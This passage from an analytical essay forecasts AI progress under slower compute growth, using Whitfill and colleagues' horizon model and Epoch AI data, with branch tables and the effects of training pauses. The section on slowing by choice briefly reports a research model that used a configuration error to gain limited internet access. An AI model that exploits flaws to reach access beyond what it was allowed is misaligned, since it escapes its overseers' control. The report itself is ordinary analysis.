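with growth rates in logarithms. The 0.454 means that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%, and r is the returns to research effort. Both are constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

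To apply the model, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research and training compute for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them. Compute and the horizons of OpenAI's models both grew steadily over the period, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

Their main check compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay almost the same. On a log-log plot, the horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after correcting for how each model's compute was split between parameters and data.

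The check supports only the link from effective compute to the horizon. It doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. With r at 0.95, a value the paper cites for OpenAI, that untested dependence accounts for about half of the projected slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues projected compute using OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. There is weak evidence that each increase in compute also lengthens the horizon by less than the last. If so, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Horizons grew faster in 2026 than the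 seven-month doubling time used in these forecasts, so AI may pass more milestones before any slowdown, which would shorten the delays.

The model can also be used to estimate algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.454 gives annual growth of 2.62 in effective compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it contributed 1.39 of that. The remaining 1.23 is algorithmic progress, equivalent to 3.4-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues' own fit gives 1.265, or 3.5-fold.

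They note that this closely matches Ho and colleagues' estimate. The match is weak support, because the new figure includes post-training and the older one does not. The new figure's 95% interval is also wide, from 0.667 to 3.614, or about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. The upper limit is so high because the calculation divides by an uncertain slope. If the slope were 0.25 instead of 0.454, the result would be 29-fold a year.

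### Four branches

The following branches use round numbers for illustration and are not a published forecast. They run for four years, from late 2026 to late 2030, and effective compute starts at 1. If training compute grows g-fold a year and efficiency grows F-fold a year, effective compute ends at (g × F)⁴.

In the last branch, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. On a log scale, twofold growth is 43% as fast as fivefold growth (ln 2 / ln 5), so the yearly efficiency gain falls from a factor of 3 to a factor of about 1.6 (3^0.43).

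| Branch | Calculation | Effective compute after four years | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms both continue | (5 × 3)⁴ | about 50,000× | 7 months |
| Compute continues, algorithms stop improving | (5 × 1)⁴ | 625× | 11 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms continue | (2 × 3)⁴ | about 1,300× | 10 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms slow in proportion | (2 × 1.6)⁴ | about 106× | 16 months |

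The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.454. The first branch reproduces the familiar seven-month doubling, which is a check that the round numbers are consistent with each other.

The last two branches have the same chips, but their results differ by a factor of 12 because of the assumption about algorithms. The branch with independent progress reaches 106× by mid-2029, about a year and a half before the other. The second and third branches end within a factor of about two of each other, although developers find no new methods in one and have far fewer chips in the other.

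The 106× result is an extreme case because it leaves out research staff and assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff to the research input, with a weight of about two-thirds, and let their number grow 1.6-fold a year. Under those assumptions the slowdown in algorithmic progress is milder:

(0.33 × ln 2 + 0.67 × ln 1.6) / (0.33 × ln 5 + 0.67 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.64

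The yearly efficiency gain then falls to 3^0.64, or 2.0, instead of 1.6.

Algorithmic progress would also slow with a delay, because past experiments remain useful for a while. Whitfill and colleagues expect progress to adjust to a new growth rate fairly quickly. In the idea-production equation, with compute for experiments doubling every year, half of the adjustment takes about 1/λ years. That is one year if λ is 1 and two years, half of this four-year scenario, if λ is 0.5. The ranges below cover those two values of λ.

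| How algorithmic progress responds to slower compute growth | Effective compute after four years |
|---|---|
| Not at all | about 1,300× |
| Depends on staff and compute, adjusts gradually | 450× to 610× |
| Depends on staff and compute, adjusts at once | 270× |
| Depends on compute alone, adjusts gradually | 180× to 270× |
| Depends on compute alone, adjusts at once | 106× |

Treating algorithms as independent of compute therefore overstates the result by a factor of between 2 and 12. A factor of 2 would matter little in a qualitative scenario, but a factor of 12 would change which capabilities the writer can plausibly describe.

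The results also depend on the starting rate of algorithmic progress. The next table repeats the two branches in which compute growth slows, using Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of that rate and the ends of its interval.

| Yearly efficiency gain before the slowdown | Algorithms continue | Algorithms slow in proportion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 256× | 53× | 5 |
| 3× | about 1,300× | 106× | 12 |
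| 3.5× | about 2,400× | about 140× | 17 |
| 37× | about 30 million× | about 8,000× | about 3,700 |

Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters more when that progress has been faster, so a writer who adopts one of the higher measured rates has more reason to explain how it would continue through a chip shortage. The 37-fold row is hard to take seriously as a forecast, since efficiency would have to rise almost two-million-fold in four years.

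### Whether compute growth will slow

Growth in training compute had not clearly slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

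Leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share grows to about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's. Sustaining fourfold growth would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of today's world output.

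Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the compute added each year doubles, as in the slow branches, if spending grows by 34% a year (2/1.49). The largest cloud companies have recently increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, which gives 2.5-fold growth at the same rate of chip improvement. In the slow branches, spending would therefore still grow, but at about half the recent rate. Total compute would take some time to slow to the new rate.

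Such a fall is plausible because spending is already close to what these companies earn. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But in November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Some of that money went on higher prices, since the cost of renting chips had risen about 30% earlier in the year.

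Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Renting chips takes almost no time, a very large data centre takes one to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030. The argument assumes that investors wait to see the returns from one stage before paying for the next, but they may not. The argument also links compute to algorithmic progress, because laboratories with fewer chips run fewer or smaller experiments.

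Power supply is the other physical limit. The International Energy Agency counts about 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide and expects another 120 by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. New transmission lines can take several times as long to build as the data centres they supply. Developers are also short of workers and gas turbines, and The Week's *Data centers* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of the planned capacity may be built in the near term.

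*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 report from Epoch AI, concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, after considering power, chips, data and delays in moving data between chips. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025 and Epoch AI has listed as the largest known run. If training compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach that size in less than four years, around early 2029, and by late 2030 runs would be more than ten times that size. The 2024 estimate may prove too cautious, but a writer who keeps training compute growing fivefold a year to the end of the scenario has to explain where the extra power and chips come from.

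Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, which supplied about a third of past growth in training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. At that pace, runs would last a full year around 2029, and developers are unlikely to let them go on much longer. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold annual growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold.

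All this makes some slowdown before 2031 likely, but growth may not fall as far as twofold and probably won't slow immediately. Laboratories can still raise their share of the world's chips and use more of their own for training. A more realistic version of the slow branches would keep fivefold growth for the first year or two. If effective compute grew 15-fold in the first year and at the slower rates for the next three, the branches would end at about 3,200× and 500×, a factor of 6.5 apart instead of 12.

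### Slowing by choice

Security problems can also slow a laboratory that has plenty of chips. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to secure its systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

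Pauses this short hardly affect a scenario to 2030. The two add up to 25 days. If all progress had stopped for that time and then resumed at 15-fold a year, effective compute would end about 17% lower. Losing 25 days in each of the four years would roughly halve its growth, from about 50,000× to 24,000×. Both estimates exaggerate the loss, since OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work and moved chips to other models. Slowing compute growth to twofold a year reduces effective compute far more, even if algorithmic progress is unaffected.

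Lasting safety requirements could set training back as much as the pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new security controls add an average of 20% to the compute needed for some parts of training. If that applied to all training, the same chips would support runs about 17% smaller, but compute would grow at the same rate afterwards.

A deliberate slowdown can slow algorithmic progress before it affects the supply of chips. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that executed code or used tools with internet access. Such work makes up much of what AI agents do in research. A scenario with a long pause should therefore specify whether the pause covers only the largest training runs or also the experiments and agents that produce new methods.

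### Errors in combining the drivers

Scale-dependent gains are easy to count twice. Suppose the threefold yearly rate in the first branch includes the 1.87-fold yearly gain that transformers make over LSTMs solely because compute grows fivefold a year. New methods then contribute only 1.6-fold a year. A writer who estimates capability from how modern transformers improve with compute should multiply 5 by 1.6, which gives 8-fold a year and about 4,100× after four years instead of 50,000×. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold avoids this error because they calculated it from the slope of modern models.

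The same effect weakens the third branch, where compute growth falls to twofold and efficiency still triples. The largest developers would bear most of the loss because, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they have gained the most from scale-dependent innovations.

Using a catch-up rate for the frontier produces a much larger error. Putting Scher's median of 16-fold a year into the third branch gives (2 × 16)⁴, or about a million, instead of 1,300. His figure belongs in the estimate of how soon other developers reach the leaders' level. Even there, the rate would probably fall after a few years of slow frontier progress, because followers would have fewer new models to copy.

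The remaining error is to change one driver without adjusting the others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms to get growth of about tenfold a year in effective compute. That is reasonable while all three trends continue. But lowering only the investment factor would make a slowdown scenario internally inconsistent, because the money that buys chips also pays for the researchers and experiments that improve algorithms.

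How closely the drivers move together depends on what causes the slowdown. If investors withdraw, laboratories lose staff and chips at the same time, and the 106× branch is a reasonable starting point. If the electricity grid is the constraint, laboratories can keep hiring, so the results that include staff fit better. Customer demand could also slow algorithmic progress while the supply of chips is still growing quickly, because a laboratory that uses most of its new chips to serve paying customers could have fewer left for experiments. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.
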